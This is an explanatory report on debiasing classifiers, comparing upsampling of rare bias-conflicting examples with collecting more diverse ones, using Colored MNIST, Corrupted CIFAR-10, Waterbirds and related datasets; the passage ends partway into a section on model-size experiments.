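# Upsampling versus collecting diverse bias-conflicting examples for debiasing classifiers

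## Shortcut features, bias-conflicting examples and the datasets used to study them

In machine learning, debiasing is the attempt to make a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes) rely on the features that define the classes rather than on features that merely accompany them in the training data. A biased training set usually contains a few examples that break this association. A practitioner can show these to the model more often, which takes almost no extra effort, or collect new and more varied ones, which can be expensive.

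A training set of handwritten digits might be coloured so that 99 of every 100 zeros are red, nearly all the ones share a different colour, and so on through the ten digits. A network can label almost all of these images correctly by colour alone. If it is then given a green 0, it will tend to predict whichever digit was usually green.

The harm from a shortcut feature depends on whether it is easier to learn than the intended one. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to read digits from images in which colour matched the digit 99% of the time. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, it read 50.34% correctly, compared with 96.41% for the same kind of network trained on images without the link. When they trained the network to identify the colour instead, with the digit as the accompanying feature, the link barely reduced accuracy,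 which was 99.97% with it and 100% without it.

Their training curves are consistent with this. While the network learned digits, its loss (the penalty for wrong answers) on images of the usual colour dropped quickly to zero. On images of an unusual colour, the loss first rose and began to fall only when the loss on the usual images was almost zero. These curves are better evidence than calling the winning feature "easier", which comes close to assuming the answer, because they show the order of learning directly. Nam and colleagues also varied the severity of the corruption, such as frost or fog, that marked each class of photograph. As severity increased across four levels, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 35.37% to 22.72%, although heavier corruption also makes the object itself harder to see.

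*Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple mathematical example to show why a classifier can still rely on shortcut features after more training. The label Y is +1 or −1. One feature always equals Y, and each of many others equals Y with probability p, which is above one half in training and exactly one half at test. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight and takes the sign of the weighted sum. With unlimited data and enough time, the weights on the unreliable features shrink to zero relative to the weight on the reliable one. After a finite time on strongly biased data, these relative weights stay above a positive constant, so the prediction still depends partly on features that carry no information at test. Bias-conflicting examples can correct this. If every unreliable feature has the opposite sign to Y in a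 share φ = 1 − 1/(2p) of the data, each of those features equals Y half the time overall. For p = 0.99, that share is about 49.5%. The derivation treats the bias-conflicting examples as fresh draws from a distribution, whereas a real training set contains only a small, fixed number of them.

In the digit example, colour is the bias attribute, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define the class. It is also called a spurious or shortcut feature. Digit shape is the intrinsic attribute, or core feature. An example is bias-aligned, like a red 0, if a rule that uses only the bias attribute classifies it correctly. Otherwise it is bias-conflicting, like a green 0. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the bias attribute, so ten digits in ten colours make 100 groups, ten of them aligned and ninety conflicting. The pool is the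 set of distinct bias-conflicting examples from which training batches are drawn.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the n training examples, where f is the model, x an input, y its label and ℓ the loss. Every example has equal weight, so in a set of 55,000 images with 491 bias-conflicting ones, the conflicting images together have 0.9% of the weight.

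### Upsampling, upweighting and subsampling

Three simple methods change that share. Upsampling draws the rare examples more often, for instance so that they make up half of every batch. Upweighting keeps the sampling unchanged and multiplies the loss on rare examples. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the weight 1/p_g, where p_g is the share of group g in the training set. Subsampling discards common examples until the groups, or the classes, are equal in size. With 54,509 aligned and 491 conflicting images, it would discard 54,018 of the aligned ones.

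Upsampling and upweighting agree in expectation. Write L_g for the average loss over group g and n_g for its number of examples, so that p_g = n_g/n. The upweighted objective is then

(1/n) Σ_g n_g · (n/n_g) · L_g = Σ_g L_g.

Upsampling that picks one of m groups at random, and then an example from that group, has the expected loss (1/m) Σ_g L_g. This differs from the upweighted loss only by the constant factor m, so the same model minimises both, but individual batches differ. With upweighting, a batch of 256 from the set above contains two or three conflicting images on average, each weighted about 111 times as heavily as an aligned one. With conflicting images upsampled to one half, the batch contains 128 on average, all at normal weight.

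The names of these methods vary between papers. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" to mean changing the probability of drawing each example, which this report calls upsampling. None of the three methods adds a distinct example, so the pool still contains the same 491 images.

### The datasets

Researchers test these methods on a few datasets, some of them artificial. The counts below for Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Biased FFHQ come from *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The other counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, with the Waterbirds names corrected.

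| Training set | Label | Bias attribute | Common examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% | digit | colour | 54,509 aligned | 491 conflicting |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | digit | colour | 52,551 aligned | 2,449 conflicting |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | object | corruption | 44,527 aligned | 442 conflicting |
| Biased FFHQ, 0.5% | age | gender | 19,104 aligned | 96 conflicting |
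| Waterbirds | bird type | background | 3,498 landbirds on land; 1,057 waterbirds on water | 184 landbirds on water; 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 71,629 non-blond women; 66,874 non-blond men; 22,880 blond women | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | relation of two sentences | negation word | 191,504 pairs without negation; 11,158 contradictions with it | 1,992 neutral and 1,521 entailed pairs with negation |
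| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 148,186 non-toxic without mention; 90,337 non-toxic with it | 17,784 toxic with mention; 12,731 toxic without it |

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour, but a small fraction of the images have another digit's colour. In the nominally 1% and 5% versions, these conflicting images number 491 and 2,449 out of 55,000, or 0.89% and 4.45%. There are ninety mismatched pairs of digit and colour, so the 1% version has five or six images per pair and the 5% version has about 27. This difference makes the dataset useful for separating the effect of pool size from that of sampling rate, as a later section does.

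Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same idea to small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each class is paired with one type of image corruption, such as frost, blur or noise. Lee and colleagues used the most severe of five corruption levels. Their ten corruptions differ from both of the sets that Nam and colleagues had built, so at least three datasets share the name. Biased FFHQ (BFFHQ) consists of real photographs of faces labelled young (10 to 29) or old (40 to 59). Nearly all the young faces are women, and nearly all the old faces are men.

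Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They placed 95% of waterbirds on an ocean or lake and 5% in a forest, and did the reverse for landbirds. They report that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. The table of group counts in Idrissi and colleagues swaps the names of both the birds and the backgrounds, so it lists the 56 as landbirds on water. Two later papers match the original. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) lists 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, and *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) divides the waterbirds into 1,057 and 56. *Mind the GAP* (2024), however, repeats the swap and describes 73% of the images as waterbirds on water. The swapped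 names do not affect training, but anyone who used them to decide which photographs to collect would collect landbirds on water instead of waterbirds on land.

Waterbirds also contains wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects the labels of three landbird species, including the Eastern Towhee, that the dataset classes as waterbirds. If any of these birds appear in the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, upsampling repeats the wrong labels.

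CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs that was not built to be biased, but 24.2% of the women in it are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men. The division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples fits it loosely, because non-blond people are split almost evenly between women and men, and only blond men are clearly rare.

The last two datasets consist of text. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training set, 76.1% of pairs whose second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" are contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the bias attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. Of the comments that mention one, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest.

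### Measuring the result

Unbiased test accuracy is accuracy on a test set in which the bias attribute carries no information about the label. It mixes two numbers:

unbiased accuracy = s × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on conflicting examples),

where s is the aligned share of the test set. With ten classes and ten values of the bias attribute s is about one tenth, and with two of each it is one half. A model that used nothing except the bias attribute would therefore score about 10% on Colored MNIST and 50% on BFFHQ. Lee and colleagues tested BFFHQ on conflicting images only for this reason.

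A network's unbiased accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on bias-conflicting images alone. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) report 73.46% unbiased accuracy and 48.78% conflicting-only accuracy for ordinary training on BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images. Nam and colleagues found a smaller gap, 50.34% versus 44.83%, on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, where aligned images count for much less of the unbiased accuracy.

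Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. It cannot exceed the accuracy on conflicting examples, since a minimum cannot exceed an average. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%; on CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the conflicting groups barely affect it. Worst-group figures are noisy when the group is small. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the result on one photograph changes their accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

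A model with 60% worst-group accuracy may thus be better than one with 73% unbiased accuracy. Even figures for the same measure are hard to compare across papers, because studies choose their settings in different ways. The 2022 evaluation study by Lee and colleagues found that several well-known debiasing papers, including the 2021 paper by some of the same researchers, did not state how they chose the learning rate and other settings or when to stop training. A validation set drawn at random from biased data is nearly all bias-aligned, so choosing by average accuracy favours models that rely on the bias attribute. The study proposes choosing instead by the harmonic mean of accuracy on aligned (a) and conflicting (c) validation examples, 2ac/(a + c). Averaged over nine methods, including ordinary training, this rule raised unbiased accuracy on Colored MNIST at 0.5% from 32.04% to 41.34%,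 but it made no difference on BFFHQ at 0.5%. It also requires labelling the validation examples as aligned or conflicting, and at 0.5% the Waterbirds validation set had only six conflicting images.

Tuning can matter more than the method under test. Sagawa and colleagues obtained their 60.0% on Waterbirds by training to convergence with default regularisation. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with the same type of network, also trained by ERM, but they chose the settings and stopping point using worst-group accuracy on validation data. The standard Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, an unusually large number for this purpose and more than twice as many as the training set has. Adding them to the training data would more than triple the number of training examples in that group.

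Bias severity, the degree to which aligned examples dominate the training set, is another source of disagreement. Lee and colleagues observe that earlier studies focused on training sets with at most 5% conflicting examples. With 0.5% conflicting examples in Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 34.61% and the best debiasing method scored 66.71%. With 20%, ordinary training scored 92.77% and beat all eight debiasing methods. The data were still biased at that level, since ordinary training was 7.28 points more accurate on aligned images than on conflicting ones.

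Baseline scores also differ between papers. When 0.5% of BFFHQ's training images were bias-conflicting, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 56.87% on the conflicting test images in the 2021 paper and 48.78% in the 2022 study. This eight-point gap is larger than the 2021 paper's seven-point improvement over its own baseline.

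## The experiment that varied pool size and sampling rate separately

Baseline scores differ so much between papers that the most useful comparison of upsampling with a larger pool is within a single experiment. Lee and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021 to motivate a debiasing method that recombines the features of existing images. They tested all four combinations of two pools of bias-conflicting images and two sampling rates on two datasets.

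Ordinary training cannot separate pool size from sampling rate. Suppose the pool holds m distinct conflicting images and a share r of all draws comes from it. In expectation, the model then minimises

(1 − r) · L_aligned + r · (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where L_aligned is the average loss on aligned images and the sum runs over the m conflicting ones. Upsampling raises only r. With r fixed, a larger m gives the conflicting images no extra weight, but it makes their average loss a better estimate of the loss on conflicting images in general. In ordinary training on n images, r equals m/n, so anyone who collects more conflicting images raises both at once.

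### Set-up and results

To vary the pool size, Lee and colleagues took the conflicting images from the 5% or 1% version of each dataset (2,449 or 491 images for Colored MNIST, 2,242 or 442 for Corrupted CIFAR-10). To vary the sampling rate, they included 128 or 2 conflicting images in each batch of 256. They call these rates 50% and 1%, although 2 in 256 is closer to 0.8%. They ran three trials per setting and measured accuracy on unbiased test images.

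| Source of the pool | Sampling rate | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dataset | 50% | 83.77 ± 2.03 | 46.99 ± 0.82 |
| 1% dataset | 50% | 67.19 ± 1.99 | 33.08 ± 0.80 |
| 5% dataset | 1% | 77.97 ± 6.00 | 36.66 ± 0.55 |
| 1% dataset | 1% | 49.91 ± 4.22 | 23.98 ± 0.00 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the three trials.

Results were better with the larger pool at both sampling rates, and with the higher rate for both pools. Two conflicting images per batch from the larger pool worked better than 128 per batch from the smaller one, by 10.8 points on Colored MNIST and 3.6 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues concluded that the diversity of the conflicting images matters more than the sampling ratio.

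The 10.8-point difference is uncertain. With three trials and a standard deviation of 6.00, the 77.97 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, allowing for unequal variances, runs from about −2.5 to 24 points, which includes zero. The same calculation for Corrupted CIFAR-10 gives an interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points, so the smaller difference is better evidence. The ±0.00 on the 23.98 is odd, because three independent trials would rarely agree to two decimal places. It may reflect a single run or a repeated random seed, but it does not affect the comparison of 36.66 with 33.08.

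### How the two effects combine

Subtracting one setting from another gives the effect of each change while the other quantity stays fixed.

| Change | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pool, at the 50% rate | +16.6 | +13.9 |
| Larger pool, at the 1% rate | +28.1 | +12.7 |
| Higher rate, with the 5% pool | +5.8 | +10.3 |
| Higher rate, with the 1% pool | +17.3 | +9.1 |

On Colored MNIST, the two strategies partly substitute for each other. Compared with using the small pool and the low rate, enlarging the pool alone adds 28.1 points and raising the rate alone adds 17.3. Making both changes adds 33.9 points, less than the 45.3-point sum of the separate gains. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the effects are roughly additive: the separate gains sum to 21.8 points, and the combined gain is 23.0.

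Part of the overlap on Colored MNIST arises because a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct. The higher sampling rate cut the error from 50.1% to 32.8% with the 1% pool, a reduction of about a third, and from 22.0% to 16.2% with the 5% pool, a reduction of about a quarter. The benefit of upsampling therefore falls from 17.3 to 5.8 points with the larger pool, but it shrinks much less as a proportion of the remaining errors.

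### How often the sampler repeats each image

At the 50% rate, 27,500 of the 55,000 draws in one pass on Colored MNIST are conflicting images. The sampler therefore draws each image in the 1% pool about 56 times per pass and each image in the 5% pool about 11 times. It draws each aligned image about once every two passes. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it draws each conflicting image about 51 times per pass with the 1% pool and about 10 times with the 5% pool.

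At the 1% rate, a pass over Colored MNIST includes about 430 draws of bias-conflicting images. An image from the 1% pool appears 0.9 times per pass on average, and one from the 5% pool appears about once every six passes. Over 10,000 batches, the 1% pool at the 50% rate supplies 1.28 million conflicting draws, or about 2,600 per image. The 5% pool at the 1% rate supplies 20,000, or about eight per image, but it gave higher accuracy.

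Lee and colleagues attribute this result to overfitting. For example, if the few conflicting digits include no scribbled ones, the network may learn the digit's shape imperfectly no matter how often those images recur. The 1% pool has about 49 conflicting images per digit, and the 5% pool has about 245. The explanation is plausible, and *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) notes that deliberately biased models tend to memorise the conflicting training images within very few epochs (passes through the data). But the 2021 experiment gives only test accuracy, which cannot show whether the network had memorised its conflicting images.

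On Colored MNIST, upsampling helped three times as much with the small pool as with the large one. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it helped about equally with both. These results also don't fit a simple version of the explanation that heavy repetition limits upsampling, because upsampling should then help least with the small pool, where each image recurs five times as often. Repetition never lowered accuracy in these experiments, but it was a poor replacement for new images. Longer training might change this, since *The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that worst-group accuracy can collapse in long runs with class-balanced upsampling. It suggests the cause is how often the sampler draws individual rare examples.

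### Comparison with ordinary training

The main results in the same 2021 paper include ordinary training on both datasets. On Colored MNIST it scored 52.09% with 1% bias-conflicting images and 82.17% with 5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it scored 25.82% with 1% and 39.42% with 5%.

These figures are closer to the choice a practitioner faces, because someone who collects more conflicting images would not then hold their sampling rate at two per batch. On Colored MNIST, upsampling 491 conflicting digits to half of each batch reached 67.19%. Ordinary training with another 1,958 conflicting digits in place of aligned ones reached 82.17%, 15 points higher. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the larger pool also did better, by 6.3 points (39.42% against 33.08%). Upsampling the larger pool added a further 1.6 points on Colored MNIST and 7.6 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

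Small differences between the two sets of results may not be meaningful. The setting with the 1% pool and the 1% rate is almost the same as ordinary training on the 1% dataset, but it scored 2.2 points lower on Colored MNIST and 1.8 points lower on Corrupted CIFAR-10. It had slightly fewer conflicting images per batch (2 instead of an average of 2.3 or 2.5), and Lee and colleagues give no separate learning rate or training length for the smaller experiment. Such details could easily account for the 1.6-point gain from upsampling the larger Colored MNIST pool.

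Comparisons with other papers are even riskier. Park and colleagues used the same numbers of aligned and conflicting digits, but with a small convolutional network instead of the fully connected one that Lee and colleagues describe. With ordinary training and 1% conflicting images, their network scored 81.73%, almost as high as the 2021 paper's result with 5%. Here the choice of network made about as much difference as a pool five times as large.

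The choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the network's weights, also matters. In a separate analysis, Park and colleagues deliberately used an optimiser that gave a weaker baseline, and ordinary training scored only 43.10% on the same 1% version. They then fine-tuned that network with upsampled images that they had identified as probably bias-conflicting, which raised accuracy to 73.20%. This 30.1-point gain is almost twice the 17.3 points from upsampling the same-sized pool in the 2021 experiment, although the two studies differ in more than the sampling.

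### Does diversity matter more than the sampling ratio?

In the 2021 experiment, the larger pool had five times as many images as the smaller one, while the higher sampling rate was 64 times the lower one. Per doubling, the larger pool added about 7 to 12 points on Colored MNIST and 5 to 6 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, while the higher rate added about 1 to 3 and 1.5 to 1.7 points, respectively. Comparing gains per doubling therefore makes a stronger case for a larger pool than comparing the raw gains does. With only two pool sizes and two rates, though, the experiment cannot show whether the gains are steady or level off in between. It also doesn't account for the work involved in each change. Doubling the rate takes almost no work, whereas doubling a pool of 491 images means finding and labelling 491 more.

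The experiment did not separate the effect of diversity from the effect of having more images. Lee and colleagues define diversity as the different valid forms that the intrinsic attribute can take within a class, such as thick, narrow or tilted digits, but their "diversity ratio" is the share of conflicting images in the dataset that supplied the pool. The larger pool has more variety because it has more images, and the experiment never compares a varied pool with a uniform one of the same size, as some later studies do. It therefore supports only the narrower claim that new conflicting images helped more than additional repeats of the old ones.

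Both pools also come from the same distribution. Every additional conflicting digit is another MNIST digit in an unusual colour, much like the conflicting digits in the test set. Newly collected photographs may be less useful, for instance if they all come from one place or one camera. The experiment therefore probably shows how much collecting helps when conditions are favourable.

The 50% rate may put upsampling at a disadvantage, because with ten digits and ten colours, a batch that is half aligned and half conflicting still links colour to digit. If red is the usual colour of 0 and the conflicting images are spread evenly over the other colours, half of the red images in the batches are zeros and each other digit makes up only 5.6%. A rule based on colour alone would be right 50% of the time, compared with 10% if there were no link. Removing the link requires 90% conflicting draws, because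 90 of the 100 digit-colour pairs are conflicting. Some of the weakness that Lee and colleagues attribute to low diversity may therefore come from the colour link that remained after upsampling.

Finally, the researchers in the 2021 experiment knew which images were conflicting. In practice, a developer often has to infer this, which is harder when the pool is small. In tests on Corrupted CIFAR-10, *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) selected likely conflicting images automatically. About 68% of its selections were truly conflicting in the 1% version, compared with 97% in the 5% version. If such selections filled half of each batch, about 34% of the batch would be truly conflicting in the 1% version and 48% in the 5% version. A larger pool would therefore also make upsampling more accurate, a benefit the 2021 experiment could not measure.

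### Later extensions

Later studies have extended parts of this design, usually by changing the share of conflicting images rather than repeating all four combinations. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) is the closest extension. One of its baselines draws equally from every combination of digit and colour, or of object and corruption, so 90% of its draws are conflicting. The table compares this baseline's results with the ordinary-training results from 2021.

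| Conflicting share (pool sizes) | Colored MNIST, ordinary, Lee and colleagues | Colored MNIST, balanced, Asaad and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary, Lee and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, balanced, Asaad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (249; 228) | 35.19 | 77.68 | 23.08 | 45.10 |
| 1% (491; 442) | 52.09 | 84.36 | 25.82 | 50.08 |
| 2% (986; 887) | 65.86 | 88.15 | 30.06 | 54.85 |
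| 5% (2,449; 2,242) | 82.17 | 91.98 | 39.42 | 62.16 |

With balanced sampling throughout, accuracy still rose with every increase in pool size. Going from the 1% to the 5% pool added 7.6 points on Colored MNIST, less than half of the 16.6 points that Lee and colleagues found at the 50% rate. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it added 12.1 points, close to their 13.9. The gains on Colored MNIST shrank as the pool grew, while those on Corrupted CIFAR-10 stayed at about five points per doubling. A larger pool therefore helps even without the 50% rate.

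Which strategy works better in practice is less consistent. Balanced upsampling of only 491 conflicting digits reached 84.36%, slightly more than the 82.17% from ordinary training with 2,449. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it reached 50.08% with the 1% pool, compared with 39.42% for ordinary training with the 5% pool. Asaad and colleagues started from a pretrained network on that dataset, which may explain part of the difference, but Park and colleagues also used a pretrained network, and their ordinary training reached only 45.66% with the 5% pool. On Colored MNIST, the same comparison favors the larger pool, since Park and colleagues' convolutional network reached 95.22% with ordinary training and 5% conflicting images. Whether upsampling can make up for a pool one fifth the size thus depends on the dataset, the network and how the developer does the upsampling.

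Asaad and colleagues also varied the effective sampling rate while the pool stayed fixed. Their method, GERNE, computes one gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) from a batch with the dataset's natural bias and another from a less biased batch. It then extrapolates beyond the less biased gradient. In expectation, this is the same as training on batches in which the share of a class that has a given bias attribute is

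α + c(β + 1)(1/A − α).

Here α is the natural share, A is the number of values the bias attribute can take, c is how far the less biased batch moves towards balance, and β controls the extrapolation. For Colored MNIST with 249 conflicting images and c = ½, setting β to −1, 0, 1 and 1.2 makes about 0.5%, 45%, 90% and 99% of draws conflicting, respectively.

Accuracy on unbiased test images improved as the effective rate rose to 45% and then to 90%, even though the network already classified nearly all of its conflicting training images correctly at both rates. This continued improvement strengthens the suspicion that a 50% rate understates what upsampling can do. Training became less stable at 99%. Tuning the extrapolation improved on plain balanced sampling by less than one point at every pool size on both datasets, but by 7.3 points on BFFHQ, where the pool has only 96 images.

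In another test, Asaad and colleagues used GERNE to predict which digits were conflicting. With a very strict threshold, it selected about 28 of the 249, all of them truly conflicting, and still reached about 70% accuracy. As the threshold loosened and GERNE selected more conflicting digits, the best results needed less extrapolation. This is consistent with the partial substitution between pool size and sampling rate in the 2021 results for Colored MNIST. It does not show that 28 conflicting images are enough, because the other 221 remained in the training data and the researchers chose β by test accuracy.

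There is similar evidence from real photographs. On BFFHQ with 1% conflicting images, *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024) varied the auxiliary set of images that its method uses to find intrinsic features. Accuracy was 75.84% when this set held a tenth of the conflicting images, 78.12% with half and 81.40% with all of them. Adding one aligned image for every conflicting one in the full set lowered accuracy to 77.48%, a slightly larger drop than removing half of the conflicting images caused.

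Other studies separate the number of conflicting examples from their share. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) enlarged a coloured-digit training set from 500 to 2,000 images without changing the strength of the colour link. On test data where the link had changed, accuracy rose from 69% to 90% with ordinary training, and from 82% to 93% in a control that used grey images and so could not rely on colour. The gap fell from 13 points to 3, even though conflicting images were no more common than before. Because the control also improved by 11 points, roughly half of the 21-point improvement in ordinary training could have come from learning digits better in general. The 2021 experiment had no such control, although its networks always had tens of thousands of aligned images to learn from.

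*Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023) found that existing debiasing methods lose a great deal of accuracy when the whole dataset is small, partly because they overfit to the very few conflicting examples. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022), adding only rare examples raised accuracy by about six points, while adding only common ones brought little or no gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. Adding five common examples with each rare one raised accuracy by less than two points more than adding the rare ones alone.

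With some recent methods, a small pool lowers accuracy much less than it did in 2021. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested a reweighting method called POTER on coloured digits. Worst-group accuracy was 98.4% when conflicting images made up 20% of the training data, 98.0% at 10%, 97.3% at 5% and 95.1% at 1%. The drop from 5% to 1% was only 2.2 points, even on this stricter measure. The test did not include ordinary training at the same shares, and POTER also relies on validation data and a feature extractor, so the reweighting may explain only part of the result.

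## Why a network memorises repeated examples

In the 2021 experiment, repeating a small pool of conflicting digits many times worked less well than drawing occasionally from a larger one. Memorisation would explain this. A network can fit an image through details peculiar to it, such as a stray pen stroke, and learn nothing that helps with new images. An overparameterised network, one large enough to classify every training example correctly, can fit all the conflicting images this way. But it could also fit most of them through the shape of the digits, so it is not obvious why it would memorise them instead. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that requires memorising fewer examples, which means relying on the shortcut when conflicting examples are rare.

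### A classifier that can memorise

Their argument uses a linear classifier. Each example has a label y and a bias attribute a, both either +1 or −1. The two are equal on aligned examples and opposite on conflicting ones. The classifier receives three kinds of features:

- a core feature, equal to y plus random noise with variance σ²_core
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus random noise with variance σ²_spu
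- N noise features, which carry no information about y or a and together form a vector of squared length about σ²_noise

The noise features correspond to the stray pen stroke. When N is much larger than the number of examples n, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's coefficients w then changes its score on that example but barely changes its scores on the others. If the noise part of w is Σ α_i x_noise,i, the classifier memorises example i when the size of α_i exceeds a fixed threshold.

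With so many noise features, countless choices of w classify every training example correctly. Logistic regression trained to convergence approaches the direction of one of them, the minimum-norm separator, which solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i.

Each memorised example adds roughly the same amount to ‖w‖², because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. A solution that memorises fewer examples therefore tends to have a smaller norm.

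Sagawa and colleagues then compare two extreme kinds of separator. One ignores the core feature. If the spurious feature has very little noise, a moderate coefficient on it fits all the aligned examples, and the classifier has to memorise only the n_min conflicting ones. There is a separator of this kind with

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²_noise.

The other kind ignores the spurious feature. The core feature is noisier, so for a constant fraction of all examples, aligned and conflicting alike, it gives the wrong answer or one too close to the boundary. The classifier must memorise these, and every separator of this kind has

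‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²_noise.

The γ terms are positive constants. When n_min is a small enough fraction of n, the classifier that relies on the shortcut has the smaller norm, and training converges to it.

The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features, and it proves that worst-group error is at least 2/3, worse than guessing, once there are enough noise features. On similar data without noise features, the reweighted classifier's worst-group error is below 1/4 with unlimited data. But the theorem's conditions are much more extreme than those in the usual datasets. It requires at least 2,000 aligned examples for every conflicting one and at least 100 conflicting examples, so more than 200,000 examples in total. The 1% version of Colored MNIST has 111 aligned images per conflicting one. The theorem proves that this kind of failure can happen, but it does not apply directly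 to the experiments described so far.

### Why repetition drops out

Neither bound contains the weight or the sampling rate of the conflicting examples. This is because of how the logistic loss behaves on separable data, meaning data that some w classifies perfectly. Scaling up such a w always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the length of w, and only its direction converges.

Suppose w = c·u, where u is a direction of length one and c is the length of w. Let m_i be the margin of example i along u, and v_i the weight on its loss. When c is large, the weighted loss on the example is approximately

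v_i · exp(−c·m_i) = exp(−c·(m_i − ln(v_i)/c)).

A weight of v_i therefore has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by ln(v_i)/c. For the 1% version of Colored MNIST, upweighting uses a relative weight of 111, whose logarithm is 4.7. This shifts the margin by 0.47 at c = 10, but by only 0.005 at c = 1,000. As c grows, the shift approaches zero and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the loss. The direction then converges to the one with the largest minimum margin, regardless of the example weights. This is also the direction of the minimum-norm separator.

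*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this fading. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument that applies directly to upsampling. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the example. The copies all lie at the same point, and the maximum-margin classifier depends only on where the points are, so adding copies doesn't change it. A new conflicting example lies at a different point and can move the boundary.

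### Repeating, collecting and discarding

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 100 of them bias-conflicting, and a classifier based on the core feature fails to fit 5% of any set of examples. The table compares the strategies by giving a rough count of the examples each kind of classifier would have to memorise.

| Change to the training set | Aligned | Distinct conflicting | Memorised with the shortcut | Memorised with the core feature |
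|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Repeat the 100 conflicting examples | 9,900 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Collect 900 new conflicting examples | 9,900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 545 |
| Subsample to 100 of each | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In this count, repeating conflicting examples leaves the shortcut ahead, but collecting new ones or discarding aligned ones can reverse the order. The order changes when conflicting examples make up 5% of the distinct examples, which equals the misfit rate. Reaching that share would take about 420 new conflicting examples, or discarding all but 1,900 of the aligned ones.

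The count is a simplification because it weights every memorised example equally and leaves out both the constants in the bounds and classifiers that use both features. It also makes collecting and subsampling look equivalent, although collecting leaves 10,900 examples for learning the core feature, compared with 200 after subsampling.

Sagawa and colleagues use the argument to motivate subsampling, and applying it to collecting examples is an inference from the bounds. These are an upper bound on the norm of the best shortcut solution and a lower bound on the norm of any core solution. They can be used to prove that the shortcut solution has the smaller norm, but not that the core solution does once conflicting examples become common.

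Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples with a noisy core feature and a cleaner spurious one. When 90% of the examples were aligned, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. When only half were aligned, large models had lower worst-group error than all the small ones. Because the total stayed at 3,000, new conflicting examples replaced aligned ones, much as they might if a developer collected more diverse data. The simulation therefore doesn't separate the effect of having more conflicting examples from the effect of having fewer aligned ones.

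### Experiments with model size

If memorisation is the problem, a model too small to memorise should benefit more from upweighting than a large one. A small model can't fit every training example, and the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-10 image networks of widths from 1 to 96 on CelebA with upweighting.

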